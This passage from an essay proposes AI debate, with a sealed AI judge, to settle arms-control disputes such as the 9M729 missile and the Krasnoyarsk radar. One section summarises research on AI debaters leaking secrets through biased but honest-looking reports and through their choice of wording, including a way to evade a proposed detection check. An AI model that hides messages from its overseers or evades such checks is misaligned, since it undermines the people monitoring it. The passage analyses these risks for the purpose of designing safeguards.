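- Russia had tested the 9M729 to less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher, and had then deployed it.
- The missile was the same in both sets of tests.

The first two claims could both be true without a violation, so the accusation depended on the third, which Russia apparently denied. The United States agreed that the 9M729 had never flown a banned distance from its mobile launcher.

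The third claim is also the hardest to prove from far away. Radar can measure how far a missile flies, but Novator was developing several similar missiles at the time, and Russia tested permitted ones from the same site. To show that two of the tested missiles were the same model, the United States may have needed intercepted signals or a source inside the program, though it has not said what evidence it had. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this complicated test pattern partly explains why the Obama administration released no "smoking gun".

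Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the missile. This may well be true, but an innocent state would have asked for the same information. Coats also said that Russia refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher tests. An innocent Russia might also have refused, since it would have had to describe some other secret missile to clear itself.

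The United States raised the issue of the SA-5 radar in the 1970s without exposing its sources, but the Soviets could end that dispute by switching the radar off. By late 2018, according to Coats, Russia had several battalions of 9M729 missiles, and it was unlikely to give them up on the strength of evidence it had not seen.

An AI debate would probably have reached the third claim within a few exchanges, which would have been progress after the United States and Russia had spent five years without addressing each other's arguments. The judge would then have asked for the evidence that the United States was trying to protect.

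More evidence about the missile's range appeared after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cited a senior Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. Ukrainian prosecutors said one of these missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometers on October 5, according to *Exclusive-Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026). Photographs of the debris showed the marking 9M729, and independent analysts thought the parts matched the missile, but Reuters could not verify where or when the pictures were taken.

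If the 9M729 can fly 1,200 kilometers from a launcher on land, it has a banned range, regardless of what Russia tested from the fixed launcher. The reported distance comes from a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019. Even so, the combat reports, which a judge in 2018 would not have had, make it considerably more likely that the American charge was correct.

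### The Russian counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of three violations of its own:

- American missile-defense tests used target missiles that resembled the banned ones.
- Armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile.
- The United States was installing Mk-41 launchers on land in Europe for missile defense, and American ships used the same type of launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

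The United States denied all three. Coats said Russia routinely responded to the accusation with such charges, along with denials and demands for information.

The Russian researcher Dmitry Stefanovich objects to this version of events. In *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, he cites the Russian foreign ministry, which says it raised concerns about the target missiles in 1999 and the drones in the early 2000s. The drone complaint went to the Special Verification Commission. In the Russian view, the commission then stopped meeting because the United States was not prepared to discuss them. Stefanovich adds that until early 2019 Russia wanted a technical solution and apparently did not insist that the United States eliminate the systems.

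Podvig and Woolf, whose paper Stefanovich was answering, had already mentioned the earlier dates in a footnote. The dates show that Russia did not invent all of its complaints to deflect the 2014 accusation, but not that the complaints were right. They also have little bearing on whether the 9M729 was legal.

Russia's third complaint later gained some support. Almost immediately after the treaty ended, the United States tested a long-range cruise missile on land from an Mk-41 launcher. The test showed that this type of launcher could do what Russia had said, but not whether the launchers in Europe were equipped to do it.

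Russia's complaints were easier to argue in public than the American charge about the 9M729. Both sides knew that the United States had drones, target missiles and Mk-41 launchers, so Russia could make much of its case without revealing secret sources. The two governments mainly disagreed about whether the treaty covered these systems.

### When rivals have a reason to show their evidence

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) summarizes a classic result in economics about when a party will reveal information it could hide. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the result separately in 1981. If a party can prove what it knows, and the person deciding assumes the worst about anything it leaves out, the party ends up revealing everything.

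For example, suppose an accuser has evidence that would make a judge 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% sure of guilt, each equally likely. If the accuser shows nothing, the judge might at first assume the average, 50%, so an accuser with stronger evidence will show it. Once the judge expects this, silence implies 0%, 25% or 50%, which average 25%, so an accuser at 50% will show its evidence too. By the same reasoning, an accuser at 25% will then do the same, and the judge can conclude that an accuser who stays silent has nothing.

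In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts extended this reasoning to cases with several interested parties. If the parties are well informed, cannot fake evidence and want opposite results, a judge can rely on them to reveal the truth, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other. Supporters of AI debate hope it will work in much the same way.

This reasoning fails for secret intelligence because showing the evidence can expose its source. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which is about company managers and investors, proves that full disclosure is possible only if revealing the information never does the discloser more harm than good. In the example above, suppose that exposing a source hurts the accuser as much as losing 70 points of the judge's confidence. Conclusive evidence would raise that confidence from 50% to 100%, a gain of only 50 points, so the accuser keeps it secret. The judge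 then learns nothing from silence, because accusers with conclusive evidence and accusers with none both stay silent.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes in its review of earlier models that full disclosure also fails if a party cannot prove that it has no evidence. For instance, a state accused of hiding test records cannot easily prove that no such records exist.

The main problem in the 9M729 dispute seems to have been how damaging it would be to disclose the evidence. The United States shared its evidence with some NATO allies, who then supported its conclusion. It was evidently willing to show the evidence to governments it trusted, but not to Russia. There was also no judge to test the evidence or hold silence against either side, and Stefanovich rightly points out that intelligence has sometimes been wrong or political.

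*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding an opponent can leave a judge worse informed when parties lose something by revealing evidence. In the model, a party with fairly good evidence accepts that loss because the judge would otherwise think too little of its case. If an opponent is likely to reveal evidence too, the party expects that evidence to correct the judge's view anyway, so it has less reason to reveal its own. Both parties may then reveal less than they would alone. In some cases this harms the judge more than hearing a second side helps, even if the two sides want opposite results.

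The effect reverses when parties lose money or reputation by hiding evidence rather than by disclosing it. Each party then reveals more because the other is present, and the judge always benefits from hearing both. A treaty could use this by letting the judge hold it against a state if inspectors later find test records that the state withheld. Such a penalty would work better on an accused state's records than on an accuser's intelligence sources, which a government would probably protect despite almost any penalty. The treaty needs to make disclosure safer for those sources.

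### Equipment that shows only the answer

Inspectors who check nuclear warheads have a similar problem. They could confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. It works like this:

1. The two states agree on what to test, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium.
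2. The owner puts the object in front of a detector, inside a closed container.
3. A shielded computer compares the reading with the agreed limit.
4. A green or red light shows the result.
5. The equipment erases the reading.

In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It measured a plutonium component from an American nuclear weapon and, without showing the officials the measurements, used lights to indicate whether the component had six properties, including a minimum mass.

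The demonstration showed that the idea could work with a real weapon part, but both sides also have to trust the device. The inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green, while the owner worries that it secretly stores or transmits the readings. Taking the device apart after the measurement would let the inspector check it for tricks, but might also reveal the secret. The two sides can instead build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. They can also test the device on objects whose contents both of them know.

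The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over each other's territory, uses a simpler limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the aircraft may carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, which limits the detail in the pictures that everyone can see.

### A sealed AI judge

A shared AI judge could apply the same principle to intelligence. Each state would give its evidence to the judge inside a sealed computer, the debaters would argue there, and only the judge's finding would be released. With such a judge, the United States could have used its best evidence about the 9M729 without showing it to Russia.

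Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements include much of the necessary technology, although they use it to check AI models rather than intelligence evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties give encrypted data to one program. The parties inspect the program's code in advance, and the hardware is supposed to run it as written without leaking the data. If the program reports only "pass" or "fail", its output can reveal little of that data.

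The hardware again has to be trustworthy. The system normally depends on approval from the hardware's manufacturer, and a Russian government would be unlikely to accept an American chip company's approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a verifier chosen by the parties may be able to grant it instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-funded states. A government protecting a spy's life would need far more assurance that the hardware is secure than a company protecting trade secrets would.

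Baker is more optimistic about such secrecy problems in AI treaties, provided that researchers develop secure ways to inspect AI chips. The United States and the Soviet Union even agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But although disclosing a base's location does not change it, an intelligence source may stop working once the other side knows about it.

A sealed judge also has a harder task than a warhead detector, because it reads files that a state supplies instead of measuring a real object. A forged radar track could look just like a genuine one. The opposing debater might notice the forgery if it could compare the track with its own state's flight records. But it would have to read the accuser's evidence inside the sealed computer, and the operators would have to erase the debater before it could report that evidence to its own state.

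An AI judge is also harder to check than a program that compares a radiation reading with a limit, which is short enough for an expert to read line by line. A modern AI model contains billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how it will behave in every case. Two governments could inspect it for months and still miss a hidden bias.

Even a yes-or-no finding reveals some information. If the judge found Russia guilty, Russia would learn that the United States had good evidence. A state could also bring many charges, or vary its tests, to work out what its rival can detect. Each finding gives at most one bit, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among a million. This is another reason to limit the number of charges.

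The greatest benefit of a sealed judge might be making a state's refusal to share evidence informative again. If both states agreed that the computer was secure, neither could easily withhold evidence on the excuse of protecting secrets. In the 9M729 case, the judge could have asked Russia for records of the fixed-launcher tests and drawn its own conclusion from a refusal. It is much more doubtful that Russia would have accepted a finding based on evidence that no Russian official had seen.

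### What an honest debater can give away

Releasing the debate's transcript can reveal far more than releasing only its finding. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) showed that a debater can win by arguing for a correct verdict and still use its choice of arguments to reveal something else. In one of the paper's examples, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

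An honest answer can unintentionally leak a secret. Suppose one half of a long list has three times as many marked entries as the other, and which half it is must stay secret. A program picks entries at random until it finds a marked one, then gives that entry as its answer. The answer is always correct, but three times out of four it comes from the half with more marked entries. If a reader started with no idea which half that was, a single answer reveals about 0.19 bits of the one-bit secret.

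Holland and colleagues analyzed deliberate leaks in a debate about the result of a long calculation with random steps. At each step, the first debater, Alice, reports the probability that the next digit is a 1. Her opponent, Bob, estimates the same probability from random samples and can challenge her report, which the judge then checks. Alice also knows a secret yes-or-no fact, which she leaks by making every report too high by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes, or too low by Δ if it is no.

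The ordinary error in Bob's samples hides a small enough bias. The researchers proved that this holds when Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150 times a measure of how strongly errors in single steps affect the final result. The chance that the judge rules for Alice is then within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability that the calculation gives the answer she defends.

However, the leak adds up over *T* rounds, growing at least in proportion to Δ² × *T*, where Δ is the bias, until the whole secret is out. Doubling the number of rounds doubles this minimum, and doubling the bias quadruples it. Similarly, a coin's slight bias is hard to detect in ten tosses but easy to detect in a million.

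Under these exact limits, information leaks slowly. Even for a calculation with little sensitivity to errors, the largest bias the proof covers is 1/2,400, so Δ² × *T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. A debate of a few dozen statements would reveal almost nothing this way. But debaters writing in ordinary language have much more freedom than Alice, because they can choose which evidence to cite, how to describe it and what to leave for later. These choices could reveal much more per round, and the theorem does not measure how much.

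In a dispute like the one over the 9M729, an American debater might be able to prove the missile's range using any of several test flights. Its choice of flight could show Russia which tests American sensors had followed best. A Russian debater's challenges could also reveal what Russian records contained, since it would be more likely to challenge a claim that those records contradicted.

A worse leak is possible if each debater reads the other side's secrets inside a sealed computer. The Russian debater could encode what it had read about an American source in the wording of an honest defense. Erasing the debater afterward would not prevent the leak if Moscow received the transcript.

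Holland and colleagues tested a partial remedy that also lets Bob challenge Alice when her reports have averaged too high or too low over a set number of recent rounds. Small errors in both directions cancel out over many rounds but a steady bias does not, so checking 100 rounds together lets Bob catch a bias about ten times smaller than he could in a single round. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice whose bias is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more checking under this rule.

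The researchers say this remedy limits only the strategy they studied and does not make transcripts confidential. Alice could presumably get around it by making her reports too high in odd rounds and too low in even ones, or the reverse, depending on the secret. Her average would look normal, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the secret.

Two rival states would do better to keep the transcript sealed and release only a finding from a fixed list, such as "violation", "no violation" or "not yet shown". They should also keep debates short. Destroying the transcript would prevent anyone from later checking whether the judge had treated both sides fairly, so they could store it encrypted, with each government holding one key and neither able to read it without the other's consent.

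## Answering a charge: the Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American analysts found a large unfinished radar in central Siberia, where the ABM Treaty allowed no new early-warning radar. The Soviet Union maintained for years that the radar was for tracking satellites. In October 1989 its foreign minister told the Soviet parliament that the radar had broken the treaty. The United States could show most of its evidence, unlike in the later dispute over the 9M729 missile, so a judge could probably have decided the main question early, although getting the radar torn down was a separate problem.

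### The rule and the site

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars because they took longer to build than any other part of a missile defense. If one country began a nationwide defense, the other would see the radars going up years before the defense was ready. Article VI(b) allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as quoted by Nitze and Timbie in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum to the American secretary of state. A radar in that position can detect approaching missiles but cannot track them across the country or guide interceptors to them.

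An agreed statement attached to the treaty covered large phased-array radars, which have a flat face of many small antennas and steer their beams electronically. According to the instructions in the State Department's volume, each side could build these for only five purposes: missile defense at a permitted site, work at a test range, early warning from the edge of its territory, tracking objects in space, and monitoring the other side's compliance. A space-tracking radar could stand anywhere and face in any direction, so the same building could be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

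In a separate history of the Soviet early-warning system, Podvig writes that the government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernize the network. The plan put it at Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk, to cover the approach from the northeast. A legal site would have been much harder to build on. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the analyst Michael Krepon, mentions Norilsk in the far north, which had a harsh climate and no infrastructure for such a project. Krepon draws on a book by two former Soviet arms-control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who recalled that Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff settled the internal debate in favor of Krasnoyarsk, mainly to save money. The Soviets could use space tracking as a cover story, which Krepon notes was not entirely false.

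American intelligence had reached the same conclusion years before the two experts wrote. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, describes an internal report from June 1986 in which the CIA concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning and that the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and be near transportation. The CIA did not declassify the report until 2000.

### The charge as a debate tree

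The National Photographic Interpretation Center, an American office that studied satellite pictures, judged that the Soviets had already been building the radar for two to two and a half years. The center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), which names the radar after a nearby town, placed it about 760 kilometers from the nearest border. The radar faced northeast, where the Soviet border was 4,600 kilometers away.

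In an AI debate, the American debater would have had to establish four points, and the Soviet debater could have won by defeating any one of them.

| Branch | American claim | Soviet answer | What a judge could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | It is a phased-array radar above the treaty's size limit | Apparently none | The size and design of the antennas |
| Location | It is far from the periphery | "Periphery" can have a wider meaning | A map and the treaty |
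| Orientation | It faces across Soviet territory | This is legal for a space-tracking radar | Satellite pictures |
| Purpose | It is for early warning | It is for tracking objects in space | Its tilt, its field of view and the orbits of satellites |

The first three branches would have been quick to settle. Podvig and Woolf report that the Soviets suggested a definition of the periphery that would have included Krasnoyarsk, but the radar would still have faced the wrong way. Soviet officials knew this. Katayev (1986), who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that December that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward. Only the exception for space tracking could have excused the radar's location and orientation, so the case depended on its purpose.

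The radar's tilt was good evidence of that purpose. A flat antenna works best straight ahead, so this one's 20-degree tilt suited it to watching for missiles rising over the horizon. Soviet early-warning radars of the same type had the same tilt. The National Photographic Interpretation Center contrasted it with an older group of Soviet radars that mainly tracked satellites, whose antennas were tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees and together covered the whole sky.

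The Soviets replied that the beam could point at a different angle from the antenna's face. The State Department's instructions for the 1988 treaty review answered with arguments about what the radar could see:

- It could not follow spacecraft from Soviet test ranges as they entered orbit or landed.
- It could not see the first orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California.
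- It might see some satellites in medium-to-high orbits, but only occasionally, and other Soviet radars could do this better.

AI debate would have suited these arguments well. The debaters could have used the radar's field of view and a list of orbits to calculate how many satellite passes it would detect each day, and how many of those passes other Soviet radars would miss. If they disagreed about the total, they could have narrowed the dispute to a single satellite pass, which the judge could have checked.

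The judge would still have had to interpret the exception. Almost any early-warning radar can detect some satellites, so if any use for space tracking were enough, a country could build such radars wherever it liked, and Article VI(b) would restrict very little. The sensible reading is that the exception covers only radars whose main purpose is tracking objects in space. It would have been best to settle this before the debate, because otherwise the Soviet debater could have claimed victory after proving only that the radar would track a few satellites.

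### The visit and the concession

In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took three members of Congress, a few journalists and an American scientist to the site. This openness was surprising. In February the Central Committee had refused to let him show Americans a laser test site, because they would have seen how old the equipment was. At Krasnoyarsk the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and Hoffman writes that nobody tried to stop them.

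A judge would have learned a good deal from the results, although Podvig and Woolf call them inconclusive. The delegation found that the radar's location and orientation conflicted with the treaty. It doubted that the radar would be much use for tracking objects in space, which was the main Soviet justification for it. It also largely agreed that the radar was unsuitable for directing a missile defense, the most alarming use the Americans had alleged.

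The two sides also discussed space tracking in the Standing Consultative Commission, where Soviet representatives had to concede that the radar would be poorly suited to the task. Podvig and Woolf learned this from a 2002 interview with Viktor Koltunov, who had represented Moscow in the commission. One person's memory is weak evidence, but Koltunov had no obvious reason to invent a concession by his own side.

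In the commission, the Soviets could admit that their explanation was weak and still deny the violation. In an AI debate, that concession would probably have decided the case, because they didn't have much of a defense on any other branch.

### The doubtful charge

Some American officials and politicians also charged that the radar would manage a missile-defense battle by tracking incoming warheads and directing interceptors toward them. The 1985 Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that the radar could run the missile defense of much of Soviet Asia.

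Twenty senators argued for this charge in a letter to President Reagan, which Powell passed on in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* in July 1988. They wrote that the radar would be about ten times as powerful as each radar in a nationwide defense that the United States had planned in 1969. They also wrote that an inland site gave the Soviets at least six minutes less warning of an attack, implying that there was no good reason to put an early-warning radar there.

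Cost is a good answer to that question, and the radar had serious weaknesses for battle management. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, wrote to Congress that such radars were open to direct attack and that nuclear explosions might interfere with them. Analysts disagreed about whether this one would suit a missile defense. Another intelligence official, Lawrence Gershwin, said that it could pass tracking data to the radars that guided interceptors, but that this did not mean the Soviets intended to build a nationwide defense.

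But *National Journal* obtained a classified 1984 CIA study and reported that the agency doubted the radar was part of a missile defense. According to another press report, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, officials and specialists saw no evidence that the Soviets had designed it for that purpose. Even the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* said in 1986 that the radar closed "the final gap" in Soviet early-warning coverage, although it added that the network could also support missile defense.

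The second charge was therefore weak but not absurd, and it gave Soviet officials something they could truthfully deny. A judge should have ruled on the two charges separately. A single question such as "Is the radar part of an illegal missile defense?" would have let the Soviet Union escape the strong charge by winning on the weak one. Conversely, a judge who was sure about the siting might have accepted the rest of the American case without looking at it closely.

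### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union made a counter-charge about two American early-warning radar sites, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Both sites were in use before the treaty. In the 1980s the United States began replacing their radars with large phased arrays. The new radar at Thule was running by late 1987, when the one at Fylingdales was still under construction. *Reagan's brolly; Gorbachev's Galoshes*, a newspaper article of January 1986, noted that the radar planned for Fylingdales was similar to the one at Krasnoyarsk.

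The Soviets argued that the new American radars in Greenland and England violated the treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's own territory. The diplomat Viktor Karpov pointed out in September 1988 that none of the five radars at the two sites in 1972 had been a phased array, and that the new ones far exceeded the size limit. He said the United States could legally have built them in Connecticut.

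The State Department's reply relied on the words "not to deploy in the future" in Article VI(b). It argued that this wording did not apply to existing sites, and that replacing the equipment at such a site did not count as deploying a new radar. The treaty did not limit the modernization of existing early-warning radars. American officials added that the Soviets had claimed a right to modernize their own network with phased arrays.

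Both readings are defensible. The American reading depends on the treaty permitting sites, though Article VI(b) is about radars. The Soviet reading would have left the United States with 1972 equipment at two sites that both countries knew about when they signed. The rule's purpose somewhat favors the American reading, since the negotiators wanted to prevent radars in a country's interior that could help defend it, and Thule and Fylingdales were far from any American city. Podvig and Woolf think the counter-charge had some technical merit.

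The Soviet countercharge never carried as much weight as the American charge, in part because the United States did not hide what its radars were for. The two sides disagreed only about the treaty's meaning, so new evidence could not embarrass Washington as it had embarrassed Moscow. The *Memorandum of Conversation* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* records that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze asked in September 1988 to send Soviet experts to Thule, and offered to drop the matter if they found no violation. Secretary of State George Shultz answered that "what you see is not as important as what we say". A visit would only have confirmed that the radar was a phased array, and Shultz's legal argument did not depend on that, so his answer was less evasive than it sounds.

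The Soviets also weakened their counter-charge by offering to drop it in a trade. Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987), in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, reminded the party leadership that Moscow had repeatedly proposed mothballing all three radars and dropping the claims on both sides. The United States refused because it considered its own radars legal. It could also wait, since the Soviet leadership badly wanted a new treaty and Washington had made the Krasnoyarsk radar an obstacle to it.

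An AI debate should treat each charge as a separate case, with its own evidence and finding. A judge following this procedure might well have found a violation at Krasnoyarsk and reported that the treaty was unclear about Thule and Fylingdales. That would have been fairer to the Soviets than the actual outcome. But the United States would have had a reason to avoid the procedure, because it would have risked two radars that it never had to defend before a judge.

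### Offers without an admission

From 1985 the Soviet Union offered more and more to settle the dispute, without admitting a violation until 1989.

| Date | Soviet offer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop building the radar | The United States gives up its new radars at Thule and Fylingdales |
| October 1987 | Stop building it for a year | None |
| By mid-1988 | Dismantle it | Neither side leaves the ABM Treaty for an agreed period |
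| September 1988 | Turn it into an international space research center | None |
| September 1989 | Dismantle it | None |

The United States rejected all but the last. In October 1987 Shultz told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that only dismantling the radar would be acceptable. The instructions for the next year's treaty review were stricter and called for the Soviets to demolish the buildings and blow up their foundations.

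That review took place in Geneva in late August 1988 and ended without an agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the United States said in its closing statement that new nuclear arms agreements were "impossible" as long as the radar stood. It also threatened to declare the radar a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend a treaty or leave it.

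The United States made that threat with no particular response in mind, and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. In July, Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, had sent the president a staff paper which said that most officials thought the radar met the definition of a material breach. Some officials warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. The Pentagon and the CIA favored declaring one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed it because the United States had no project it wanted to start in violation of the treaty, while the Soviet Union could build a national missile defense fairly quickly if the treaty ended. The government ordered a study of possible responses five years after it found the radar.

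Shevardnadze raised the idea of a space center with Shultz in September and asked why anyone should destroy a costly building that scientists could use. Shultz did not object to a space center but wanted no phased-array radar left there, "in whole or in part", because the Soviets could convert it back. Karpov suggested replacing the transmitter's antenna with a dish. Shevardnadze complained that the Soviets were not sure what the United States wanted.

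It was a fair complaint. Nitze and Timbie soon sent Shultz a clearer answer. Any solution had to remove the site's early-warning capability and ensure that building an illegal radar there would take the Soviets as long as the negotiators of 1972 had expected. The two antennas and their buildings therefore had to go, but the power supply and other support structures might stay.

In October the Soviet government handed the radar to its Academy of Sciences, still without admitting anything. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). The Americans were determined to get an admission that the Soviets were equally determined not to give.

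In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to dismantle the radar, and Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar built at Krasnoyarsk for convenience and to save money. In October Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling had still not begun by February 1990, according to the Bush administration.

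### Why the denial lasted and what ended it

Shevardnadze said that the leadership had taken four years to sort out the facts about the radar. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper on possible trades. In that paper, Zaikov and his colleagues never wrote outright that the radar was illegal, but they called all the "other" American accusations biased and untrue, which suggests they knew the one about Krasnoyarsk was valid. Katayev's 1986 note is stronger evidence that officials knew, although it does not prove that every minister had read it.

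The Soviets probably kept denying the charge for several reasons. Ustinov, who had backed the site, remained defense minister until he died in December 1984, so an early admission would have had to come from the people responsible. The Soviets had also spent heavily on the radar and lost little by denying the charge, since the United States had not decided on a penalty. While they denied it, they could also hope to get something in return for giving up the radar. The 1987 paper treats dismantling as a last resort, to be offered only if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. An admission would also have helped Reagan defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he announced in March 1983 to develop a nationwide missile defense, something the ABM Treaty prohibited.

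By 1989 the Soviets had more to lose by holding out. American officials reportedly told them that it would be hard to conclude START, or to get the Senate's consent to it, while the radar remained. Gorbachev wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons. He also wanted to protect the ABM Treaty from Reagan's missile-defense program, which was hard to do while the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. The radar was worth little by comparison. Podvig writes that the gap in radar coverage it was supposed to close posed no serious danger, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and not suited to a disarming first strike.

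Authors differ on how much the evidence contributed. Podvig and Woolf say in their account of the case that it was strong enough to convince the Soviet Union to admit the violation, but their general conclusions put more weight on the parties' commitment to arms control. Arms Control Wonk also stresses politics, saying that Gorbachev "wanted and needed" a treaty and had to accept what that required. Hoffman gives more credit to Soviet insiders such as Velikhov and Katayev, who worked against secrecy and deceit.

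Politics seems to explain the timing of the Soviet admission better than the evidence does. Katayev conceded the violation in private almost three years before Shevardnadze did so in public, and the evidence hardly changed in between. The strength of the evidence may explain why the United States could hold out for complete dismantling. Both houses of Congress voted almost unanimously that the radar was a violation, and prominent American supporters of arms control agreed. With a weaker case, Washington might have had to accept a trade involving Thule and Fylingdales.

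### What an early finding would have done

An AI debate could probably have reached a correct finding on the radar's siting by 1984 or 1985. The facts were visible from space, and the United States could have argued most of its case without revealing much about its own satellites. The judge would have had some difficulty because the radar was unfinished, and the Soviet debater could have promised equipment that nobody had seen. But the radar's location, tilt and limited view of satellites already made it hard to believe that it was meant for space tracking.

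The Soviet debater would not have conceded, because its government would have told it to defend the space-tracking story. Moscow could also have kept the truth from it. A debater that had read Katayev's note might have given something away under cross-examination. If it knew only the cover story, it could have defended that story without contradicting anything in its files. The rules could require each state to give its debater all the relevant records, and penalize the state if withheld records turn up later. This would be hard to enforce, since the Soviet records came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

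An early finding would not have removed the radar either. The Soviet leaders of 1984 wanted new treaties less than Gorbachev did later, and they might have ignored it. The finding could also have done harm by strengthening the Americans who wanted to leave the ABM Treaty. Podvig and Woolf think it helped that the United States stayed in, and without the treaty Gorbachev would have had one less reason to give up the radar. But a neutral finding might have been more useful to officials like Katayev in internal arguments than an accusation from Washington. The history does not show which effect would have been stronger.

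### Making it worthwhile to concede

A treaty can reward an accused state for conceding before the judge decides. The reward has to be large enough to persuade a guilty state to concede, but too small to persuade an innocent one.

Suppose that a state found guilty loses 10 units of money, prestige and equipment, and that the judge is right 70% of the time, about as often as the people who heard debates on COVID-19. A guilty state that denies the charge loses 7 units on average, so it will concede if it would lose less than 7 by conceding. An innocent state that defends itself loses 3 on average, because the judge wrongly finds against it 30% of the time, so it will also concede if it would lose less than 3 by doing so. The loss from conceding should therefore be between 3 and 7 units, or between 1 and 9 if the judge is right 90% of the time. If the judge does no better than chance, no level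 of loss from conceding will separate the guilty from the innocent.

States will not know these numbers exactly, and an innocent state may care more about its honor than about the average result. The example still shows why a reward cannot make up for a poor judge, and why the Soviets had so little reason to concede in 1983, when they faced no judge and no agreed penalty.

A good reward for conceding reduces the violator's loss without leaving it better off than if it had complied. The United States was willing to let the Soviets reuse equipment from Krasnoyarsk, and perhaps keep the power supply. A treaty could also give a state more time to dismantle if it concedes, or call the result a correction instead of a violation. It should not offer new concessions from the other side, such as the ten-year promise the Soviets hoped to get, because a state could then break a rule just to have something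 to trade.

Letting a state save face can make a dispute easier to settle. In the smaller dispute over radar parts near Gomel, Shevardnadze insisted there was no violation but told Shultz that removing the equipment would not be a problem. The following month, the Soviets offered to destroy the parts. They had much less to lose there than at Krasnoyarsk, but they also did not have to admit a violation.

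The treaty should set the penalties before anyone knows who will need to use them. In the American debate of 1988, the threat to leave the ABM Treaty was not very believable, because leaving would have hurt the United States at least as much as the Soviet Union. A penalty should be something that the accuser would want to use and the accused would notice, such as extra inspections at the violator's other radars, or a ban on completing any new radar until the illegal one is gone. Blocking the next treaty worked on Gorbachev, but it would put no pressure on a government that did not want one.

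An automatic halt to construction would have been especially useful. The Soviets kept building for about four years after the United States found the radar, and every year gave them more to lose by admitting it was illegal. The treaty could require work to stop once a judge decides there is a serious case, and allow it to resume if there is no final finding within, say, six months. Without the time limit, a rival could hold up legal projects with one charge after another.

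Finally, a finding should say exactly what the violator has to do. At Krasnoyarsk the two governments spent much of 1988 arguing over whether it was enough to remove some equipment, install a different antenna or hand the site to scientists. Under Nitze and Timbie's second test, the answer depends on how long it would take to build an illegal radar from whatever remained, which is a technical question. Debaters could argue about that too, and the judge could compare the likely construction time with and without each building. The violator would then know what to demolish, and the other side could check by satellite that the buildings were gone.

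## Checking a disputed measurement: Soviet nuclear test yields

The United States was right about the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it was probably wrong to accuse the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above the agreed limit. From 1981 to 1990 it repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The American seismometers worked well, but analysts overestimated the yields, the amounts of energy that the explosions released. They converted the seismic readings into yields with a formula that fitted tests in Nevada, and corrected it too little for the rock under Kazakhstan.

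### The missing calibration

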